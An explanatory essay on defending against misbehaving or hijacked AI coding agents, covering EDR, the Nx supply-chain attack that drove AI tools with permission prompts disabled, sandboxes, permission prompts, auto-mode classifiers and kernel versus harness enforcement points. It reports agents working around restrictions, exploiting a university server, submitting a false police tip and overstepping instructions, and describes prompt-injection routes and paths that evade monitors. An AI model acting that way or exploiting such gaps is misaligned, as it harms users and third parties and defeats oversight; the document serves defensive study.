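ADR's sensor runs once an hour. If an agent leaks a file just after a run, the sensor won't collect the evidence for nearly an hour, and the analysis takes another 18.5 seconds on average. At Uber, ADR found hundreds of passwords, keys and other credentials that employees' agents had sent outside the company, but often too late to prevent the exposure. In response, Uber added a simple check inside the agents that scans prompts for credentials before they leave the laptop.

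The context is also sensitive, because people type things such as customer details, unreleased plans and passwords into agents at work. Uber removes secrets from the stored records where it can, lets only security staff see them and keeps them for 13 months. These precautions are sensible, but they still leave a large archive of employees' conversations that would be valuable to a thief.

Canale and Soulis, by contrast, built a detector that never records prompts or file contents, but they warn that hourly reports together form a timeline of when a person works with an agent. European data-protection law requires employers to collect only what they need for a stated purpose. In France, an employer with at least fifty staff must also consult the works council before introducing such monitoring. A company that wants ADR's level of detail would have to show that less intrusive monitoring wouldn't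 be enough, and the semantic gap is probably its best argument.

The sensor relies on files that the agent writes under the user's account, so a hijacked agent with command-line access might be able to change them before the sensor's next hourly run. The recorded reasoning is also text that the model produced, and it may leave out what influenced the model's choice.

### The Nx compromise

On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own account of the attack, reports that Nx is normally installed about six million times a week. The attacker had proposed a change to Nx with shell commands in the title, and an automated check of the title ran them. This eventually gave the attacker the token, a kind of password, that Nx used to publish to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

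The malicious versions contained a script that ran automatically after installation. It collected GitHub and npm tokens, searched the machine for AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded what it found to a public repository on the victim's GitHub account. npm removed the main packages after about four hours. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), which reproduces the maintainers' security advisory, adds that some victims installed Nx without choosing to, by opening a code editor with an Nx extension that fetched the latest version to check its number.

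The script started each AI tool with an option that turns off its permission prompts, and gave it a written request to search the disk and save a list of files of interest to `/tmp/inventory.txt`. The agent only had to list file names, while the script carried out the theft.

Endpoint tools could have recorded much of this. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, ran one of the malicious versions under a monitoring product from his company, StepSecurity. The product recorded `npm install` starting the script, and the script running `gh auth token`, which prints the user's GitHub token. It also flagged connections to GitHub's API as abnormal for a package installation. This was a vendor's test of its own product, run after the malware was known, on an automated build system that does much the same thing every time. The connections would stand out less on a developer's laptop, which contacts GitHub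 all day. But the process tree would have been just as unusual there, and the script also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. A good EDR rule could have caught that without any AI-specific logic.

It isn't clear how often this happened. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that Wiz contacted more than 50 affected organisations, and that for the vast majority that contact was the first sign of the attack. Many of them presumably had EDR on their laptops. The script did nothing on Windows, though, and companies may monitor their Macs and Linux machines less closely.

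Unusually, the script in this case passed its request to the AI tool on the command line, so any product that records full command lines would have captured the attacker's instructions in plain English. Even so, the instructions might not have revealed the attack. Wiz found that the attacker changed the wording during the attack. An early version asked for cryptocurrency wallets and keys, which is suspicious. A later one asked a "file-search agent" to list configuration files, which a developer might well type when taking over an unfamiliar project.

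The agent's own activity would not have stood out either, because coding agents search through folders at the start of many tasks. The suspicious part was that an installation script had launched the agent with its permission prompts off. EDR vendors can write a rule for that, but developers also run agents this way in legitimate automation, which is one reason the option exists.

Most of the harm came from ordinary malware copying tokens from known places, and the AI tools contributed less than the headlines suggested. Wiz estimates that about half of the victims had an AI tool installed, that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and that the AI part of the theft worked in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files the AI tools took, compared with over 2,000 in the attack as a whole.

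The aftermath also shows that late detection is still useful. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories containing them, and attackers used such tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. An alert within an hour would have come too late to stop the token theft, but revoking the tokens then would have prevented much of the later exposure.

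If an attacker had reached the same agents through prompt injection, EDR would have had even less evidence to detect. With the request to list configuration files hidden in a web page, there would have been no malicious script and no unusual process tree. The log would have shown the user starting the agent and the agent searching the disk, as it does in normal use.

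## Why do sandboxes and permission prompts not settle what an agent may do?

If a log can't show whether an agent's action was good, sandboxes and permission prompts offer a way to block bad actions before they happen. The main coding agents ship with both, and they prevent a good deal of harm. But a sandbox mostly controls where an action can have effects and doesn't determine whether the user wants it. Permission prompts leave that judgment to users, who are poor at making it hundreds of times a day.

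### Confinement and authorization

Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement from authorization, which people tend to conflate when they talk about containing an agent. Confinement means that the agent can affect the outside world only through a checked boundary. Authorization means deciding which effects to let through.

When confinement works, it holds even if the model is completely hostile. Every effect must pass a check before it leaves the sandbox or becomes irreversible, and nobody outside observes a blocked effect. This requires that there is no unguarded way out and that the host computer and the checking software are sound. An agent that uses a cloud model also needs one permanent opening, because it has to send what it reads to the model provider. Hempel and colleagues treat that connection as inside the boundary and assume that the provider isn't working with the attacker.

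Even a well-confined agent can do the wrong thing, because it has to be able to send some data out to be useful. An ordinary sandbox controls what the agent can reach with a list of permitted folders and network addresses. The list is a coarse form of authorization, because it permits a destination for every purpose or for none. In the status-report task, the harmless upload and the leak need the same entries on the list, so the sandbox allows both.

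If the user kept `servers.csv` out of the sandbox, no injected instruction could leak it, but the agent also couldn't check its figures against the file, which the user wanted it to do.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy named this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's Fortran compiler was in a system folder called SYSX and recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to the folder. Ordinary users didn't have that permission. The same folder held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

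The compiler could also write debugging output to a file the user specified. One user gave the name of the billing file. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources. The operators had given it a licence for the statistics, and the user's permissions covered the user's output. When the compiler opened a file, it could not indicate which authority it was using. This caused the problem even though nobody broke in and the operating system applied its rules correctly.

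Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that carries permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for writing to it that they could give the compiler, so the attack fails without any extra check.

A prompt-injected agent is in much the same position as the compiler. A stranger who can't open the user's `.env` file in effect gives the agent the file's name, and the agent opens it with the user's permissions. If the file is inside the sandbox, opening it breaks none of the sandbox's rules.

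Capabilities would help here too, but an agent is harder to protect than a compiler. The Tymshare user supplied the file name in a known place, so a programmer could have changed the compiler to open that one file with only the user's permissions. An agent has no such known place because the user's request and the stranger's text share one context. The Tymshare attack also needed a file that the user had no right to change, but the status-report leak needs only what the user deliberately gave the agent, so capabilities wouldn't prevent it.

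### What the coding agents' sandboxes restrict

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox that Claude Code gained in October 2025. It applies to the tool that runs shell commands, and operating system features enforce its limits, so they also cover any script or program a command starts. By default, commands can read and change files in the current project folder but can't change files elsewhere. Network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which connects only to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The user turns the sandbox on with a command and can add or remove folders and domains.

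A sandbox's limits on file access and network access depend on each other. An agent with open network access could send out any private key it managed to read. If an agent could change any file, it could alter the system files that keep it in the sandbox and so gain network access.

Codex has similar defaults for ordinary project work. Commands can write in the project folder, and network access stays off until the user allows it. Bolin points out that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's sandbox software can wrap MCP servers too, but someone has to set that up for each server.

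Details like this matter because one unguarded exit can defeat a sandbox. On Linux, Anthropic offers an optional filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. Without the filter, a sandboxed command might be able to get an unsandboxed program to act for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem. Pirch and colleagues examined four personal agents, including NemoClaw, which is designed to run another agent inside a controlled environment. Several protections across the four still failed against attackers with modest abilities. Running these agents safely took detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration, and most people who install a personal assistant don't have the knowledge or patience for that.

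Users also open the sandbox up on purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. An agent may need the package registry to install packages, the code-hosting site to publish a fix, and a database on another machine to run some tests. Each addition is sensible, but a code-hosting site that accepts the user's fix can also accept a copy of the user's secrets. Anthropic revised its own designs partly because of failures along permitted outbound paths, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

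The best figures on how users loosen restrictions cover Claude Code's permission rules, which determine when it has to ask for approval, rather than its sandbox. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python at another 43%. The interpreter rules are hardly narrower, since a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

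### The case for a closed sandbox, and what it costs

A defender of sandboxes could reply that these problems call for stricter ones. The agent could run in a virtual machine with a copy of the project, no passwords or keys, and no network connection except to the model provider. Even if a malicious web page misled the agent, or its own judgement was poor, the worst it could do is ruin the copy. Classifiers and permission prompts don't offer this protection, which works without anyone having to detect the attack, guess the user's intent or trust the model.

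Some evidence suggests that such boundaries hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In the runs that used the company's own sandbox tooling, automated monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something it shouldn't. They did find models using mistakes people had made in configuring the sandboxes, although none of these cases compromised outside systems. Monitors can miss things, but the result suggests that configuration is a more common weakness than the sandbox mechanism.

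A closed sandbox can allow a few valuable actions. Claude Code's web version runs each session on a remote server and keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy. When the agent tries to publish code, the proxy attaches the real credential only if the code is going to the branch configured for the session. This is close to one of Hardy's capabilities. A prompt-injected agent can't use the user's GitHub account for anything else, because it never holds the real credential.

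This arrangement is probably right for a lot of coding work, but it leaves a gap because the results are meant to be used outside the sandbox. *Beyond permission prompts* seems to overstate the protection when it says that a successful prompt injection inside the sandbox is "fully isolated". An injected agent can put a malicious script in the project folder, where it has permission to write, and the script gets the user's full access when the user later runs it outside the sandbox. Similarly, the proxy checks which branch the code goes to, but can't check whether the user would want the code.

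The larger drawback is that isolation makes agents less useful. An agent in a closed sandbox can't look up current documentation, install an unfamiliar package, reproduce a bug that occurs only on a shared server or file a ticket about it. Personal assistants are affected even more, since they can do little without access to email and a calendar. Hempel and colleagues measured a similar effect with a monitor that refused every action it could not justify under its written policy. Agents with this monitor completed 42.7% of harmless tasks, about half as many as undefended agents.

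So most users end up somewhere in the middle, with a partly open sandbox and a person who decides about the rest.

### Asking the user

Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because commands that stay inside the sandbox's limits no longer need approval. This figure doesn't measure safety, but having fewer prompts matters for safety because people have limited attention.

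Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier count. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows they will push back in other settings, though people often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

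An experiment in the same report is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

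The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own at risk. A developer responsible for a live customer database would presumably be more attentive. But the low stakes don't explain the decline over a session, which looks like ordinary habituation.

Some rough arithmetic shows why people stop reading. Suppose a developer gives an agent four tasks a day, each task takes 300 tool calls, and a quarter of the calls need approval:

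4 × 300 × ¼ = 300 prompts a day.

A developer needs about 15 seconds to read a command and think about what it touches. At that pace, 300 prompts a day take 75 minutes. At three seconds each they take 15 minutes, but the developer is mostly just clicking. If a sandbox removes 84% of the prompts, 48 remain, and reviewing them carefully takes 12 minutes. Apart from the 84%, these inputs are guesses, and a developer running several agents at once could easily face more prompts. Still, the estimates suggest that a sandbox and a careful user work much better together than either does alone. The remaining prompts are also more likely to deserve attention, since they concern actions outside the sandbox's limits.

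Permission prompts don't help when an always-running agent starts work at three in the morning. The agent must either wait for its owner to wake up or go ahead without asking.

#### A prompt that came too late

A permission prompt can't protect even an attentive user from code that runs before they answer it. When someone starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, it asks whether they trust the files there. In October 2025 Anthropic published a security advisory (CVE-2025-59536) for a flaw in this dialog. In versions before 1.0.111, code in a project could run before the user accepted. An attacker only had to prepare a project with suitable configuration files and get someone to start Claude Code in it.

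Anthropic fixed the flaw, and users with automatic updates received the fix. It was an ordinary bug, and it broke the old requirement that a reference monitor check every access before it happens. But even with the repaired dialog, the user's decision is difficult, because they have to approve a whole folder at once, often before reading any of it. Many people start an agent in an unfamiliar project because they want help understanding it.

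### Letting a classifier approve

If people approve nearly everything, perhaps software can review the actions instead. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode", in which a language-model classifier decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

In auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project need no approval, on the theory that the user can review edits later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Claude receives the reason for any refusal and usually tries another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

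The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Injected text mostly arrives in results, such as a fetched web page, so it can't directly influence the classifier. The agent also can't sway the classifier with its explanations. A separate scanner checks the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds an apparent injection.

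Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| What Anthropic measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, in 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for unauthorised actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

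In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier does attempt real authorization, but it fails at the hard part, working out how far a vague request extends.

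The status-report leak would test the same judgement. The classifier would probably receive both the command that copied the inventory into the report and the upload that followed, and it might well connect the two. It would also receive the user's request to post that file, and would have to decide whether the request covered the new contents. Auto mode did stop a similar action inside Anthropic. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

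#### How good is it?

In the experiment with the swapped prompts, auto mode did much better than the testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so having an equally inattentive person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have added almost no protection.

Results on other tests vary a lot. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports that 81% of risky actions got through in a stress test of 128 permission scenarios. The testers made those scenarios ambiguous on purpose, so the figure doesn't estimate the miss rate in everyday use. Many of the risky changes also never reached the classifier, because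 the agent made them by editing files in the project. The tests suggest that the classifier is good at recognising actions that look dangerous but much weaker when permission depends on what the user meant.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time in Codex's Auto-review mode and 19.03% of the time with full access and no reviewer. So automatic review seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Codex. The test provides much less evidence about Claude's classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Only 0.09% succeeded with permission prompts and the classifier both switched off.

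The funding of this comparison is a reason for caution, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published it. The attacks were also fixed in advance. Hempel and colleagues cite a public contest in which participants who could revise their injections after each failure got past deployed defences.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may well choose manual approval for riskier work, and because another model graded the sessions.

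Auto mode is very likely an improvement for most users, who were clicking through the prompts anyway. Anthropic doesn't claim more than that. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original announcement, advised using the mode in isolated environments. That advice makes sense because a classifier only checks a command before it runs. If the classifier wrongly allows a command, only a sandbox limits what that command can do.

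### Trouble without an attacker

Much of the discussion of agent security is about prompt injection, but an agent can be unsafe even when it reads only trustworthy material. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to make changes to a live database. Neither incident involved prompt injection. Anthropic calls such agents "overeager", meaning that they were trying to do the job and went further than the user would have approved.

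A larger set of cases became public on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

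Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes one case, in which a scientific tool on a university's website returned an error. Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in a script on the site and used it to run commands on the university's server. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form although its instructions were to stop before that step.

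The case that drew the most attention involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, an automated test required Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that one of the pages belonged to a site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

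An ordinary sandbox probably has no rule that would have stopped this. The test required access to websites, and a list of permitted domains can't separate reading a page from submitting a form on it, because both connect to the same site. Allowing the agent to read pages but not submit forms would require checking what it sends as well as where it sends it.

A person reviewing each action might have caught the false tip, but the test was meant to run a great many actions automatically, so nobody reviewed each one. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay unacceptable.

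These were mostly a developer's tests, and someone using an agent on a laptop would rarely send it to random websites. But the behaviour could easily carry over, since agents on laptops run into errors and restrictions all the time. Anthropic has responded in part by changing training that had rewarded models for getting around the limits of their tools. It also built automatic checks that detect and block such actions. These stopped every reported case when tested, but the test was fairly easy because Anthropic already knew about those cases. It has also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards catch this behaviour reliably.

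## Where on the device can an agent's actions be checked?

Sandboxes, permission prompts and classifiers check an agent's actions against a policy at different places, called enforcement points. The place matters as much as the policy because a check can judge only the actions that pass through it, using the information available there.

Suppose the agent in the status-report task runs a script that posts `report.txt`. The model's request goes to the harness, which passes it to the tool that runs shell commands. The tool starts a shell, the shell starts the script, and the script requests a network connection from the kernel. The request can be checked early in this chain, but it doesn't show what the script will do. A check near the end can catch the connection whichever program opens it, but little more than the address is available at that point.

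Products check an agent's actions in four main places: a gateway between the agent and its tools, the harness, a policy engine inside the agent's process, and the kernel.

### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway is a separate program that receives an agent's tool calls, compares each one with a policy and forwards the ones it allows. It gets the full request, including the tool's name and arguments. It runs outside the agent, often on another machine, so a hijacked agent can't easily tamper with it and one gateway can serve a whole company.

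Microsoft runs a gateway as part of Agent 365, its service for managing agents. In spring 2026, it previewed a feature that uses Defender, its security product, to evaluate an agent's attempted actions at the gateway and block malicious ones before they run (Microsoft, 2026).

A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. Trent notes that Microsoft's gateway covers only calls that go through the company's own MCP service or to tools a customer has registered with Agent 365. The harness connects directly to MCP servers on the same laptop, so those calls produce no network traffic to intercept. Shell commands aren't MCP calls, so a gateway can't check most of a coding agent's work.

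An administrator can narrow the gap by sending local MCP servers' traffic through the gateway and blocking other network connections. This requires cooperation from whoever configures each agent and whoever runs the network, and it has to keep working whenever a user installs a new tool.

### Inside the harness

The harness receives every tool call before it runs, so it is the obvious place for a check. Permission prompts and Claude Code's auto mode both work there. A check in the harness can use the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation so far.

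*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents are built, describes harness settings as layered. Users set preferences, projects specify which tools and files are available and which commands need approval, and organisations add rules that projects can't override. A company can therefore restrict an agent without changing the model.

Many harnesses also offer hooks, which are points in the loop where the harness calls an outside check and waits for the result. A security vendor can use hooks to add checks to an agent it didn't write.

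The weakness is that the harness can't observe what a tool does once it starts running. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. The project may require the agent to run the tests before committing, but the harness only receives a request to run the script, with no mention of a commit. The harness could read the script first, but scripts call other programs, as software builds do constantly, so the script's text may not show every action.

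These checks also depend on the agent's maker, who has to build them and route every tool call through them. They run under the user's account, so they often lack the separation from the agent that a reference monitor requires.

#### A policy engine in the same process

Developers who build their own agents can put a policy engine inside the agent's process. This is a library that checks each tool call against written rules before the harness runs it. It could, for example, refuse a payment above a certain amount. Progent, a research system of this kind, has rules based on tool names and arguments.

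Only someone who can modify the agent can add such an engine, so it is of little use to a company whose staff install Claude Code or Codex. It also shares the agent's memory, so an attacker who takes over the process can probably disable the engine too. It can observe roughly the same actions as the harness's own checks and, like them, can't observe what tools do once they start.

### The kernel

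Every program's requests reach the kernel, so a check there can catch the commit whether the agent runs it directly or hides it inside nested scripts. The check needs administrator rights and an operating system that supports it, but it doesn't need the agent maker's cooperation, which is a big advantage on a machine with several agents.

ActPlane enforces rules on agents from inside the Linux kernel. If an administrator loads a rule before the agent starts, the agent can't weaken it. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.9% on agent tasks and up to 8.4% when compiling a large program, so speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle.

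The main limitation of checking actions in the kernel is the semantic gap that also hampers EDR. The kernel has no access to the prompt, tool name or conversation. ActPlane also doesn't inspect file contents, so it can't detect that someone has pasted an inventory into `report.txt`.

Zheng and colleagues looked at 1,361 rules that 64 popular software projects had written for their agents. About 45% concerned events that a kernel check could enforce, such as running a command or opening a file. Another 38% depended on what was in a file, and the remaining 17% concerned things like explaining the agent's reasoning. That leaves more than half the rules that ActPlane can't enforce. Many of the rules about file contents concerned programming style, so the share ActPlane can enforce might be quite different for rules about security alone.

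A kernel refusal can also be hard for an agent to interpret, because ordinary operating-system controls return a short error code with no information about which rule the agent broke or how to comply. Agents often work around obstacles, so a bare "permission denied" might just lead the agent to try something else. ActPlane returns an explanation instead.

### What guardscope found

Vendors rarely say which actions their checks miss. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tried to measure these gaps. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect and eight designs for a system of checks, including one with no checks. They worked out in theory which paths each design should check, then ran all eight on real software.

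An action counts as checked if it crosses an enforcement point, where the policy can be applied to it. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a general block on network access, stops it. It counts as bypassed if it takes effect without crossing an enforcement point.

The researchers had a real harness carry out 15 fixed actions without a language model, so every run was the same. Before each run, they sent an action that the policy had to refuse, to make sure the check was working. They then compared the log of the control (the gateway, harness or other software doing the checking) with a separate sensor's record of what happened in the kernel. The gateway was a Microsoft product, and the kernel control was ActPlane.

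| Position of the check | What it can inspect | Paths it should always check, of 15 | What it checked in the test, of 15 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, remote tools only | Contents of the request | 1 | Only the tool calls sent over HTTP |
| Gateway, local tools routed through it too | Contents of the request | 3 | All 7 tool calls |
| Harness permission checks | Tool name, arguments, session | 5 | All 7 tool calls |
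| Policy engine in the process | Argument values | 5 | All 7 tool calls |
| Kernel | Paths, addresses, process history | 13 | 7 of the 8 other actions, no tool calls |

#### The paths that only the kernel can check

Five of the 15 paths cross no enforcement point short of the kernel:

- operations that the harness's own code performs directly;
- requests to another program on the same machine, which acts on them or passes them on;
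- jobs handed to a scheduler or system service;
- processes that keep running after the tool call that started them has finished;
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

Adding a gateway to the harness's checks gives the defender more information about tool calls that the harness was already checking, but leaves the same five paths open. Even a kernel control can check a scheduled job only if the job eventually does something that the control monitors.

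The classification of direct operations is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-reading and file-editing tools as an example, but Claude Code can ask for permission before it edits a file, so the harness can check the request, though it doesn't check the file operation that follows. This difference is small if the harness works as intended, but it matters more if the harness has a bug or an attacker has taken it over.

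#### The gap between the position and the product

The kernel's score of 13 paths is an upper bound because it assumes a control that monitors everything visible from the kernel. ActPlane checked 7 of the 15 actions in the test, allowing six and killing one process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls because it had no monitoring point for the channels that carry them, and it missed one network action because of another known gap.

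A kernel control could in principle monitor those channels too, but it would provide little information. At the kernel level, a tool call to a local server appears as one program sending bytes to another, whereas the harness receives the tool's name and arguments.

The two kinds of control complemented each other well in the test. The design that combined harness checks with a gateway covered the seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, and ActPlane checked seven of those eight. Running both should have covered 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend such a combination but didn't test it.

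#### How far to trust the results

The 15 actions tested only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls to a local server, direct operations and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 come from analysis alone. The paper also measures coverage, meaning whether each action crosses the control, so the control may have checked an action and still decided it incorrectly. A policy that approved everything would score as well as a correct one, provided every action crossed it.

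The tests ran on Linux servers, whereas most people use agents on Windows or Mac laptops. The main finding should carry over, since a gateway on any system can't inspect traffic that never reaches it. But the kernel figures depend heavily on one product, and other kernel controls could do better or worse. An EDR sensor that only records an event may not be able to stop it.

Coverage alone also doesn't prevent the status-report leak. Controls in the harness and the kernel could both check the upload and reasonably allow it, since the user asked for it and the site is approved.

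### The price of working in the kernel

Because the kernel offers the broadest coverage, many security vendors put as much of their software there as possible. The risk became obvious on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for Falcon, its EDR product. The part of Falcon that runs inside the Windows kernel processed the update and tried to read memory it was not allowed to access. When an ordinary program does this, only that program crashes. Because this code ran in the kernel, it crashed Windows, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

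Microsoft estimated that the update, which involved no attacker, affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and many of the machines had to be repaired by hand.

Microsoft has since been moving security products out of the kernel. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), it released a first private preview in June 2025 of a Windows platform that lets antivirus products enforce their decisions from user mode, the restricted mode ordinary programs run in. A bug in user mode should crash only the antivirus program. Since April 2025, antivirus vendors have also had to meet new requirements to keep the right to sign drivers, software that runs in the kernel.

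Microsoft is making this change gradually. It still supports other companies' kernel drivers and says it won't stop vendors from using them where Windows offers no replacement. It expects the amount of driver code in the kernel to fall significantly over several years.

Agents and their tools change quickly, so the rules that control them will probably need frequent updates. That is risky in the kernel, where a frequently updated file crashed Falcon. A sensible compromise is to keep the part that intercepts an action small and stable, and make the complicated decision in a program outside the kernel. The designer then has to decide what happens to the action if that program crashes or takes too long to respond.

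Linux offers another compromise in eBPF, the facility that ActPlane uses. Linux verifies an eBPF program before loading it, which makes a crash much less likely. But Toyoda and colleagues found that ActPlane failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried, so they had to keep to one version for their test. A company can't easily do that on laptops that install updates every month.

### Microsoft Defender's three checks

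For agents on laptops, Microsoft has mostly put its checks in the agent's loop. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, announced a preview of "runtime protection" for local agents in Defender on 2 June 2026. It relies on the hooks that agents such as Claude Code provide, and scans for prompt injection at three points:

1. When the user submits a prompt, Defender scans the prompt.
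2. Before a tool runs, it scans the tool call.
3. After the tool finishes, it scans the response.

In the status-report task, the user's prompt and the agent's call to read the template are both harmless. The response to that call contains the template's hidden instruction to include the server list, so scanning the response is Defender's best chance to catch the attack. If Defender misses the instruction, it can still scan the later calls that copy the inventory and upload the report, but those calls look much more ordinary than the instruction.

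Runtime protection gives Defender some of the context that EDR lacks, but only where an agent exposes hooks. In *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, Pisinger treats runtime protection as an addition to EDR and least privilege, not a replacement for either.

The scans look for attacks, so they don't detect other problems. If the agent included the server list just to make the report more complete, there would be no injected instruction to find. It also doesn't seem possible to give Defender a rule such as "never send anything from the inventory". The hooks could support such a rule, since they provide the tool call before it runs, but enforcing it would require a different check from the one Microsoft describes.

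#### Block, audit or off

An administrator can run the feature in block mode, in audit mode or not at all. In block mode, Defender stops the action, tells the user what it blocked and why, and sends an alert to the security team. In audit mode, it lets the action go ahead but records what it detected and sends a low-priority alert.

Microsoft recommends that a company start in audit mode on a few devices, review the alerts for one to two weeks and report any false positives. The company can then extend audit mode to more devices, and switch to blocking once the alerts prove accurate. This is sensible, because a tool that keeps interrupting developers with false alarms will soon be turned off. But audit mode provides no protection, and if no attacks occur during the review, it mainly shows how often Defender raises false alarms. Unless the company stages some attacks itself, it won't learn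 how many real ones Defender would miss. Microsoft's announcements of the feature don't give a detection rate either.

#### Which agents it covers

The first version protected only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, an independent analyst's report from that month, described the coverage as a "narrow but important range of AI agents". Microsoft's November summary of new security features, *Ignite 2026* (2026), says runtime protection is now generally available on Windows and also covers OpenClaw and the chat mode of ChatGPT Desktop.

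If an agent has no suitable hooks, Defender can instead inspect the traffic between the agent and its model provider, according to Appel's guide for administrators, *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*. Appel lists OpenClaw and ChatGPT Desktop among these agents. The method doesn't work with some kinds of encrypted connection.

Toyoda and colleagues put proxies that handle only model traffic in the same category as no enforcement, because an agent's actions don't pass through them. That seems to underrate Defender's version a little, since it may prevent a harmful action if it blocks a poisoned web page before the page reaches the model. But once the model has chosen an action, a check on this traffic can't control what the tool does.

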